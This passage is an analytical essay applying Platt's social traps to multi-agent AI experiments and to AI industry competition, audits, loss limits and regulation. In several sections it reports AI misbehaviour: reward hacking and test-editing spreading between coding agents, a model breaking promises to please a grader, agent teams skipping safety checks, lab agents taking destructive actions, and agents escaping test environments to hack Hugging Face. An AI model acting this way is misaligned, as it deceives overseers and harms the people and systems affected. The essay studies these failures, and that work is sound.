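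*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games, Harvest and Cleanup, with five agents in each. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and slows the growth of apples. Every game starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow. The aquifer is some way from the orchard, so an agent that cleans it gives up picking apples while the others eat. Cleanup is a missing-hero fence if one agent can keep enough apples growing to benefit from its own cleaning, and a commons fence if that takes several agents.

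Ordinary learning agents failed at both Harvest and Cleanup. They failed again when Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained five unaided agents with a different method. The agents' rewards declined over training in both games.

Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents found rewarding. With five agents, each one's new reward was

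u = r − (α/4) · (total by which others are ahead) − (β/4) · (total by which it is ahead of others)

where r is the agent's own reward from apples, and the comparisons use everyone's recent rewards. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent's recent reward is 2, one rival's is 10 and the other three have 2 each. Envy then costs the agent (5/4) × 8 = 10 points. Guilt costs the rival only (0.05/4) × 32 = 0.4.

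Guilt helped in Cleanup, but envy did not. In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, even when only one of the five agents had it. Agents could fine one another, and envious agents fined overpickers while the overpicking was happening, which turned a distant loss into an immediate one. Fines probably suit Harvest better because agents there only have to stop overpicking, while in Cleanup they have to do the cleaning.

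This is some of the best support for distinguishing Platt's traps from his fences, because the two games needed different remedies. But the games also have different maps and growth rules, which may be why the remedies differed.

### Five language models and a lake

Language models are trained on text about overfishing before they play such games. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five copies of a model shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken and talked it over. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishing ended. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, used the same mathematics.

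Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely. If they each take 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, and the third catch empties it. Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

Suppose four agents each insist on catching 12 tons a month. The fifth can save the lake by taking only 2, which brings it 24 tons over the year, 8 fewer than it would get by letting the lake collapse. In Platt's classification, this is a missing-hero trap. If the four each insist on 13 tons instead, it becomes a commons trap, because the lake runs out in the fifth month even if the fifth agent never fishes.

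Most of the fifteen models in the 2024 study never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Several smaller models used up the whole resource in the first month. Letting the agents talk to each other cut overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

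Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. The models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. If that diagnosis is right, many of these five-member groups were in an ignorance trap, unlike Hardin's herdsman, who knows what the extra cow will do to the pasture and adds it anyway. A control like Perolat and colleagues' lone agent would separate the two cases, because if a model also empties a lake it fishes alone, its neighbours can't be the cause.

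Newer models do better, but far from perfectly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Rehm's version is harsher than the original because each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out permanently if it can't get them from its catch or its savings. In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

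| Fish supply | Lasted all 12 rounds, without laws | Nobody starved, without laws | Lasted all 12 rounds, with laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 72.5% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking, just enough for five | 20.0% | 5.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking, too little for five | 20.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 2.5% |

The better results with laws in the top row could be chance, given the number of comparisons. The laws made little difference in the other two rows. The bottom row isn't a fair test of restraint, because no pattern of fishing alone could feed all five.

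When fish were too scarce, agents could save the group by exiling a member. Across all three levels of supply, about one in six proposals would have removed someone named in the preview, but only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then put different versions of one such law to a vote. Approval was 8% when voters saw who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round. Two-thirds of voters mentioned the later removal in their reasons, so most understood it.

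Under scarcity, such a law works like a social fence because it requires a loss now for survival later. Voters accepted it much more readily when the loss was postponed, partly because they did not know who would be removed. But when Rehm truthfully told them whom the later removal would affect, approval was still 33%, four times as high as for immediate removal. Delay seems to have mattered to these models, even though no reward was updating them.

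### Do models that reason contribute less?

A public-goods game is a simple example of a fence, because each player gives up something now for a benefit that everyone shares. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played one for 15 rounds. Before each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without these powers. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members divided it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

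| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 tokens on average. The models trained to reason before answering all gave less than the other models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning drives models towards individually rational choices that hurt the group. But o3-mini gave more, on average, when it reasoned for longer. The models also differ in many other ways, so the table can't show that reasoning itself made them give less.

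The gap has since disappeared in at least one set of tests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in games they played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. In one of these, a three-player public-goods game, each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2. This finding doesn't directly contradict the 15-round results, because playing once removes any chance to build trust. The same models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts about payments or hand their decision to a mediator.

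Rehm's results conflict more clearly. When fish were too scarce to feed five members, extended reasoning raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. But in all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, the models removed members from the group, which is not what most people mean by cooperation.

### Work that belongs to nobody

Agents that work as a team can neglect a shared duty even when they have no reason to compete. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to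 $1,000 or less.

Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

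Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the explanation Darley and Latané gave for why their bystanders stayed silent. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger they had found. The single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The link was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

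As in the volunteer's dilemma, it helped to settle whose job safety was. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, usually helped, and adding a written safety specification made this more reliable. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work.

But a volunteer's dilemma arises only if volunteering has a downside for the volunteer, and it isn't clear that it had one for these agents. They may have learned in training that going beyond an assignment lowers their score, in which case the expected punishment acted as a social fence. Or each programming agent may have seen only its own module. If the first explanation is right, agents should stay within their assignments even after seeing the danger, and some did. The second explanation fits the agents that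 never ran the finished program.

Other studies of bystanders among language models are less informative than they sound. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), agents that imitate people were slower and less likely to help a victim when more bystanders were present. The groups had two, three or six members, as in Darley and Latané's experiment. A model trained on descriptions of that experiment could reproduce the result without any sense of shared responsibility.

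Shehata and Li (2026) studied conformity, despite the title of their paper, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. A bystander may hold back because somebody else might act, but the researchers told each model that other AI models had already agreed on an answer, which was wrong. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5.4 went from 100% correct alone to 23% with two such peers. Gemini 3.1 Pro also conformed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

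### Are copies one actor or many?

In most of these experiments, each group was made up of copies of one model. Platt's classes of group traps assume separate actors, each with something to gain at the others' expense. If copies always chose alike, a commons dilemma would be easy for them. In Dawes's game with poker chips, either all the copies would show blue and get $1 each, or all would show red and get nothing, so a copy that knew this would show blue.

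GovSim's lake scenario is evidence against relying on this, because copies of the weaker models overfished together in the first month. Agents that reason alike can make the same mistake at the same time, and they don't necessarily treat one another's choices as linked to their own.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarity between agents helps and hurts coordination. Two copies of a Qwen model had to take eight targets in ten steps without talking. They succeeded in 96.7% of games when both had to choose the same target at the same time, but in only 40.7% when they had to choose different targets, because they kept colliding.

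If two agents choose among eight targets with the same set of probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight, whatever those probabilities are. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must avoid a collision with eight targets left, then six, four and two. Their best possible chance of doing so is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. To do better, the copies must differ in how they choose, and at the most predictable setting, calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" was not enough.

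Asking each agent to predict the other helped them split up but made them worse at meeting. In a version of GovSim without conversation, it helped only a little. Five copies kept the resource going for 32% of the available rounds on average, compared with 26% without predictions. An agent that expected the others to harvest took this as a reason to harvest first. The figure rose to 85% when the prompt had each agent work out a division of labour from the situation and its own label. (These are shares of rounds, so they aren't comparable with the survival rates above.)

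It seems best to count actors by what they stand to gain or lose rather than by whether they share parameters. Each of GovSim's five agents has its own catch and can gain when another holds back, so they are a group in Platt's sense. The nine agents writing the sepsis program had one task and no separate payoffs, so they are closer to one actor that defeated its own purpose, like the pairs that kept putting money into a losing investment. Their neglect is not a group fence unless they turn out to have had something to lose by stepping in.

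Using copies of the same model matters most where safety depends on an agent noticing a fault. Suppose each of five checkers misses a fault 20% of the time. All five miss it 0.03% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies that overlook exactly the same faults. The rate for real copies is probably somewhere in between. Shehata and Li also found that models yielded more to simulated peers from their own family than to a mixed group, which would make agreement among copies even less reassuring.

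Bad habits can also spread between agents that are not copies of each other. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that when one coding agent learns reward hacking in training, agents that work with it can adopt the behavior, so one agent's failure can become the group's. This is a social trap for the group only if the group also bears the loss.

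### Harm outside the games

The apples, fish and tokens were all simulated, and the sepsis patients were synthetic records. These experiments are good evidence that groups of agents can overuse a resource or neglect a duty when the rules make it tempting or easy, but they provide little evidence of how often deployed agents work under such rules.

Srinivasan and colleagues cite one study that came closer to real use. Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent several weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory, and the agents obeyed people they shouldn't have and took destructive actions. But the researchers were provoking them, and an agent that gives in to an attacker isn't in a social trap.

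Groups of agents have also done damage without being in one of Platt's group traps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were trespassing, not overusing something they shared, and the harm fell on Hugging Face and OpenAI.

A company could test for a real commons trap among agents that share a limited service, such as a database that slows down when it gets too many requests. If each agent resends its request after a delay, all of them will wait longer. The company could then run one agent alone on a proportionally smaller service. If the lone agent learns or decides to wait and the group does not, sharing the service causes the trap. If the lone agent also floods the service, the problem is how it handles delays.

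## Traps inside traps, and Platt's ways out

The alcoholic in Platt's article is in several traps at once. The body craves the next drink. Family and friends keep the drinking going by how they respond to it and to one another. The corner bar needs regular customers, and the liquor companies behind it compete for sales. All of this happens within a culture that relies on alcohol for its social life and, Platt writes, for most of its major business, government and military decisions.

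Platt calls these nested traps and thinks they are much harder to solve than simple ones. An alcoholic who stops drinking for a month still has the same friends and walks past the same bar. Platt expects that a society like this could reduce the number of alcoholics but never to zero, as with traffic deaths. For violence in the media, he thinks there might be no cure without an authority that could change every loop at once.

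Traps are nested only if they sustain one another. A drinker's money keeps the bar open, and the open bar makes it harder for the drinker to stop. A smoker stuck in traffic is in two traps, but they aren't nested because neither sustains the other.

### From rivalry to cheating agents

AI development may have a similar structure. Competition rewards companies for getting high scores quickly, so they train their models for those scores, and the models learn to get them by cheating.

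There is reasonable evidence that high benchmark scores and speed benefit AI developers. Meta got publicity from its chatbot's second place on LMArena. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI had a reason to stress this disadvantage, since it makes the pause look more generous. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers or how much investment a few extra benchmark points bring in, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

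Companies do train for scores in one sense, because reinforcement learning consists of raising a score. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers began making little progress from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning for models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning had a large effect. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

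Much of that gain was real skill at mathematics and programming. Rivalry may not explain the switch, since a company without competitors would also have tried a new method when progress with the old one slowed. The claim that competition makes developers rely more on reinforcement learning is only an inference.

The strongest evidence is for the step from training to cheating. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning than the related V3, cheated far more often, and a late version of o3 broke promises when it predicted that the grader would reward doing so. But nobody has shown that fiercer competition produces more cheating. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests, and those companies compete as hard as anyone. Customers don't want an agent that edits their tests, so competition can also discourage cheating, at least where customers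 notice it.

The traps would be nested only if cheating also intensified the rivalry between companies. This could happen if gaming a benchmark made a model look better than it is and other companies rushed to catch up. There seems to be no documented case of this.

Secrecy is a better-documented connection between traps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Rivalry therefore made the company harder to check. A company that outsiders can't check may find it easier to keep a bad habit, though this is again an inference.

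The innermost level also differs from Platt's example, because the alcoholic suffers whereas an agent that cheats usually loses nothing. It seems more accurate to describe the AI case as one group trap, the race, which may contain a self-trap for some companies and passes some of its pressure on to models through training.

If pressure runs only one way, from one trap to the next, breaking any link protects whatever comes after it. A company that closes the loopholes in its training tasks could then get more honest agents no matter how hard it races its competitors. If the traps are truly nested, the other loops would tend to undo the repair.

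### Six remedies

Platt says there are five ways out of social traps but lists six. He recommends an authority for commons traps but doesn't otherwise match remedies to particular classes of trap, so the last three columns are an attempt to do that for AI.

| Platt's remedy | Platt's example | AI measure | Suits | Would not fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring later consequences forward | Warning labels on cigarettes | Tests that can block a launch | Self-traps that depend on delay | The race, a commons trap |
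| Add rewards or penalties | Taxes and incentives to reduce pollution | Fines and legal liability | Commons traps | The missing-hero fence around reporting incidents |
| Change the long-run outcome | Penicillin | Better control of dangerous models | Traps in which the later loss is an accident | The commons fence around shared research |
| Reward an alternative | Diet cola | Training that gives more weight to long-term satisfaction | Self-traps such as flattery | The race, a commons trap |
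| Get outside help | A bank that collects Christmas savings | Outside auditors | Self-traps that depend on ignorance | The race, a commons trap |
| Set up a higher authority | Fish and game commissions | A regulator that licenses models | Commons traps | Ignorance traps that the regulator shares |

Making the consequences arrive sooner doesn't end the race, because the payoffs don't depend on delay. If one of five developers gains 3 by speeding up, and each of the five loses 1 as a result, the one that sped up is still 2 better off, even if the loss comes the same afternoon.

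A penalty could change this if developers expected to lose more than 2 from it. If a regulator catches one offence in four, the fine has to be above 8. Platt doubted that punitive laws prevent much, except where detection is likely and payment is fairly quick, as with traffic offences.

The European Union can impose large fines, but probably not quickly. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the European Commission gained powers on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month,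 over agents that had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July, more than four months earlier. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers also argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

Penalties can make a social fence higher, because a fine for an incident also discourages a company from admitting to it. If admitting an incident costs a company 10 and a hidden one has a 25% chance of coming out, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed 40 before admitting it is cheaper on average. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 October the US government required all AI companies to report security incidents, without specifying what would happen to those that didn't. If that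 is right, companies can't yet make this calculation.

Penicillin changed the long-run outcome by making syphilis curable. Safety research could do something similar for AI. If better controls cut the harm that each developer's speeding up does to every developer from 1 to 0.5, five racing developers would each come out 0.5 ahead and the trap would disappear. But each would gain 2.5 instead of 2 by speeding up, so they would have more reason to race, and they'd be back in the trap if the controls worked less well than they thought. Inventions can't overcome the fence around shared research, because nobody wants to pay for the invention.

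Rewarding an alternative can lead people into another trap. Besides diet cola, Platt suggests smoking a pipe instead of cigarettes, but pipes cause cancer too. After an update made its model flatter users, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That is a better target, but a model could learn to game it too. Rewards are also an expensive way to stop a race. Someone would have to pay each of the five developers more than 2 to hold back, or more than 10 altogether, whereas a fine that everybody takes seriously costs little beyond the inspections.

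### Auditors that companies hire themselves

Platt's main example of outside help is the work of Tharp and Wetzel, who treated delinquent children through a "mediator", such as a teacher or an adult friend. The mediator gave the child marks for attention or reading, which the child could exchange for television or horse riding. Within a few weeks the child's behaviour began to change, and then so did the attitudes of parents, police and friends. The therapists could then leave.

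AI companies will soon have outside oversight too. In September 2026, they signed a safety accord at the White House. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord included independent audits and that President Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

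The accord had no deadlines until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted several (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board review. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

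Anthropic has promised more than this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and would also report incidents.

A company hires its auditor and may be able to censor the report, as Anthropic did with METR's, whereas the child did not hire Tharp and Wetzel. An auditor can still help a company that wants to find its own mistakes. People also choose the bank that collects their Christmas savings, and it helps them because they want to save. But an auditor can't do much for a company that already knows the risk and is racing because its rivals are.

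### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

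The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, each developer would promise not to go below a given loss until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed Pachocki's measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Pachocki repeated the call in an MIT Technology Review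 interview published on 7 December: "We must establish a stopping point."

In Platt's terms this is a side agreement, like splitting the profit in the dollar auction. His real-world example was the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. OpenAI, by contrast, measures its loss on its own code, which no rival can see.

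Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company tests on different code, so the numbers aren't comparable. A company can also game the measure. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

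Anthropic is a competitor, but the last objection doesn't depend on trusting it. GPT-4o and o1 would have fallen on the same side of any limit based on loss, although o1 was much more capable. Like Platt's pipe, the limit would block one kind of training and reward another, and models learn to cheat in the kind it rewards. Any workable agreement would probably need to cover both kinds and let outsiders check them. Kaplan's proposal does include evaluators inside the companies.

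### Three bills in Congress

A fish and game commission can set limits and enforce them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US bills that would create a similar regulator for the most advanced AI. All three would place it in the Commerce Department and give it the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Limits on speed |
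|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | None described |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None described |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm others | The regulator may set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" |

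The SAFE AI Act addresses the race best because it would slow every American developer at once, so none would fall behind another by obeying. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer now. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if the president signed it in January 2027. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

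None of the three is law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. An American law would also do little about developers in China.

### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

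After an earlier summit, the United States announced slightly more substantial measures, a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, which Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). How much such a channel can achieve depends on which game the two countries are playing. Better information might be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need inspections and a penalty, and nobody has the authority over both countries to impose one.

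### Is it easier with many competitors or few?

Platt suggests that an authority may be easier to set up among many competitors than among two or three, because a large group can more easily deal with one strong member who wants special treatment. But the economist Mancur Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily, mainly because each member gets a larger share of the benefit.

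Suppose an authority would be worth 30 in total to a group of equal companies and would cost 8 to set up. With three companies, each gains 10, so any one of them would benefit even if it paid the whole cost. With five, each gains only 6, so none will pay for it alone. With a hundred, each gains 0.3 and may not even take part in discussions about setting it up. But a larger group can more easily make a company obey, because a company that refuses faces 99 equals in a group of a hundred and only one in a group of two.

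So Olson's argument is about who will contribute to starting an authority, while Platt's is about who can resist it. Whether a large group has the advantage that Platt describes depends on the voting rule. It does if a majority can bind the rest. But if everybody has to agree, and each member independently has a 90% chance of doing so, a group of two succeeds 81% of the time, a group of five 59% and a group of twenty only 12%.

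Frontier AI developers are a small group. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Representative Scott Franklin saying that the original FRONTIER Act focused on a "handful of companies". Six companies agreed on the White House deadlines about two months after the accord. This seems to support Olson, but the government organised the talks, so the companies did not have to solve Olson's problem themselves. The result was voluntary, as Platt might have expected from a group in which any strong member can leave.

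Platt's historical examples don't settle the question. Only three countries negotiated the test ban, and it held. The international whaling body had many more members, but Platt admits it had no "teeth" against Russian and Japanese whalers.

A legislature can avoid the problem of companies that refuse, because it doesn't need their consent. Olson's argument then becomes a warning about lobbying. A clause in one of the three bills could be worth billions to each of six companies, while its benefits are spread over hundreds of millions of people, few of whom will ever read it. Strong bills have still appeared, but none has passed yet.

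### Does the type change the remedy?

Some research suggests that binding contracts work as a remedy for both traps and fences. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes AI agents that can propose contracts to transfer reward between agents. Any agent can refuse a contract, but an accepted contract is binding.

In their example, two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, so each ends up with −1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both players sign because they expect −1 each with the contract and −2 each without it.

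Christoffersen and colleagues prove that a wide enough choice of contracts leads self-interested agents to the best total outcome in any game of this kind where every agent can see everything. In their experiments, their training method for such contracts did about as well as or better than a central controller in both Harvest and Cleanup. When Hughes and colleagues gave agents envy or guilt instead, the two games needed different remedies. A good contract would also have different terms in each game, with a payment for cleaning in Cleanup and probably a charge for overpicking in Harvest. But anyone can work out those terms from the payoffs without classifying Harvest as a trap and Cleanup as a fence.

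The proof requires that nobody can break a contract and that everyone can tell who has misbehaved. AI developers meet neither condition. A binding agreement between companies to slow down might also be illegal under antitrust law. The gains may be split unfairly as well, since the agent that proposes the contract can keep all of them.

Without such contracts, it matters more which class a case belongs to. Take a company that releases models after too little testing:

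| Diagnosis | Remedy | What happens if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trap | The company adopts longer tests | If the real cause is the race, it loses customers and shortens the tests again |
| Missing-hero fence | The company protects employees who object | If executives gain from shipping on time, they hear the warning and ship anyway |
| Commons trap | A regulator makes every company run the tests | If the company was only short-sighted, it waits 18 months for a rule it could have adopted next week |

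The middle row resembles what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when two employees reportedly gave a warning that executives did not act on. More protection for whistleblowers would not have solved that problem.

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that Platt's names for the traps are unnecessary. Anyone who asks who bears the loss, and whether one actor could end the trouble alone, will choose the same remedies without Platt, and economists already ask such questions about pollution. This objection is hard to answer for the commons class, where Platt's advice is close to standard economics. It is weaker for fences, because an analysis of payoffs alone would not show that someone may still have to arrange a first meeting after the legal risk has gone.

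An experiment could show whether the labels help. Researchers could give two groups of policy staff the same descriptions of ten AI cases, including the payoffs, their timing and who bears the loss, but teach only one group Platt's types. If both groups chose the same measures, the labels would not have helped.
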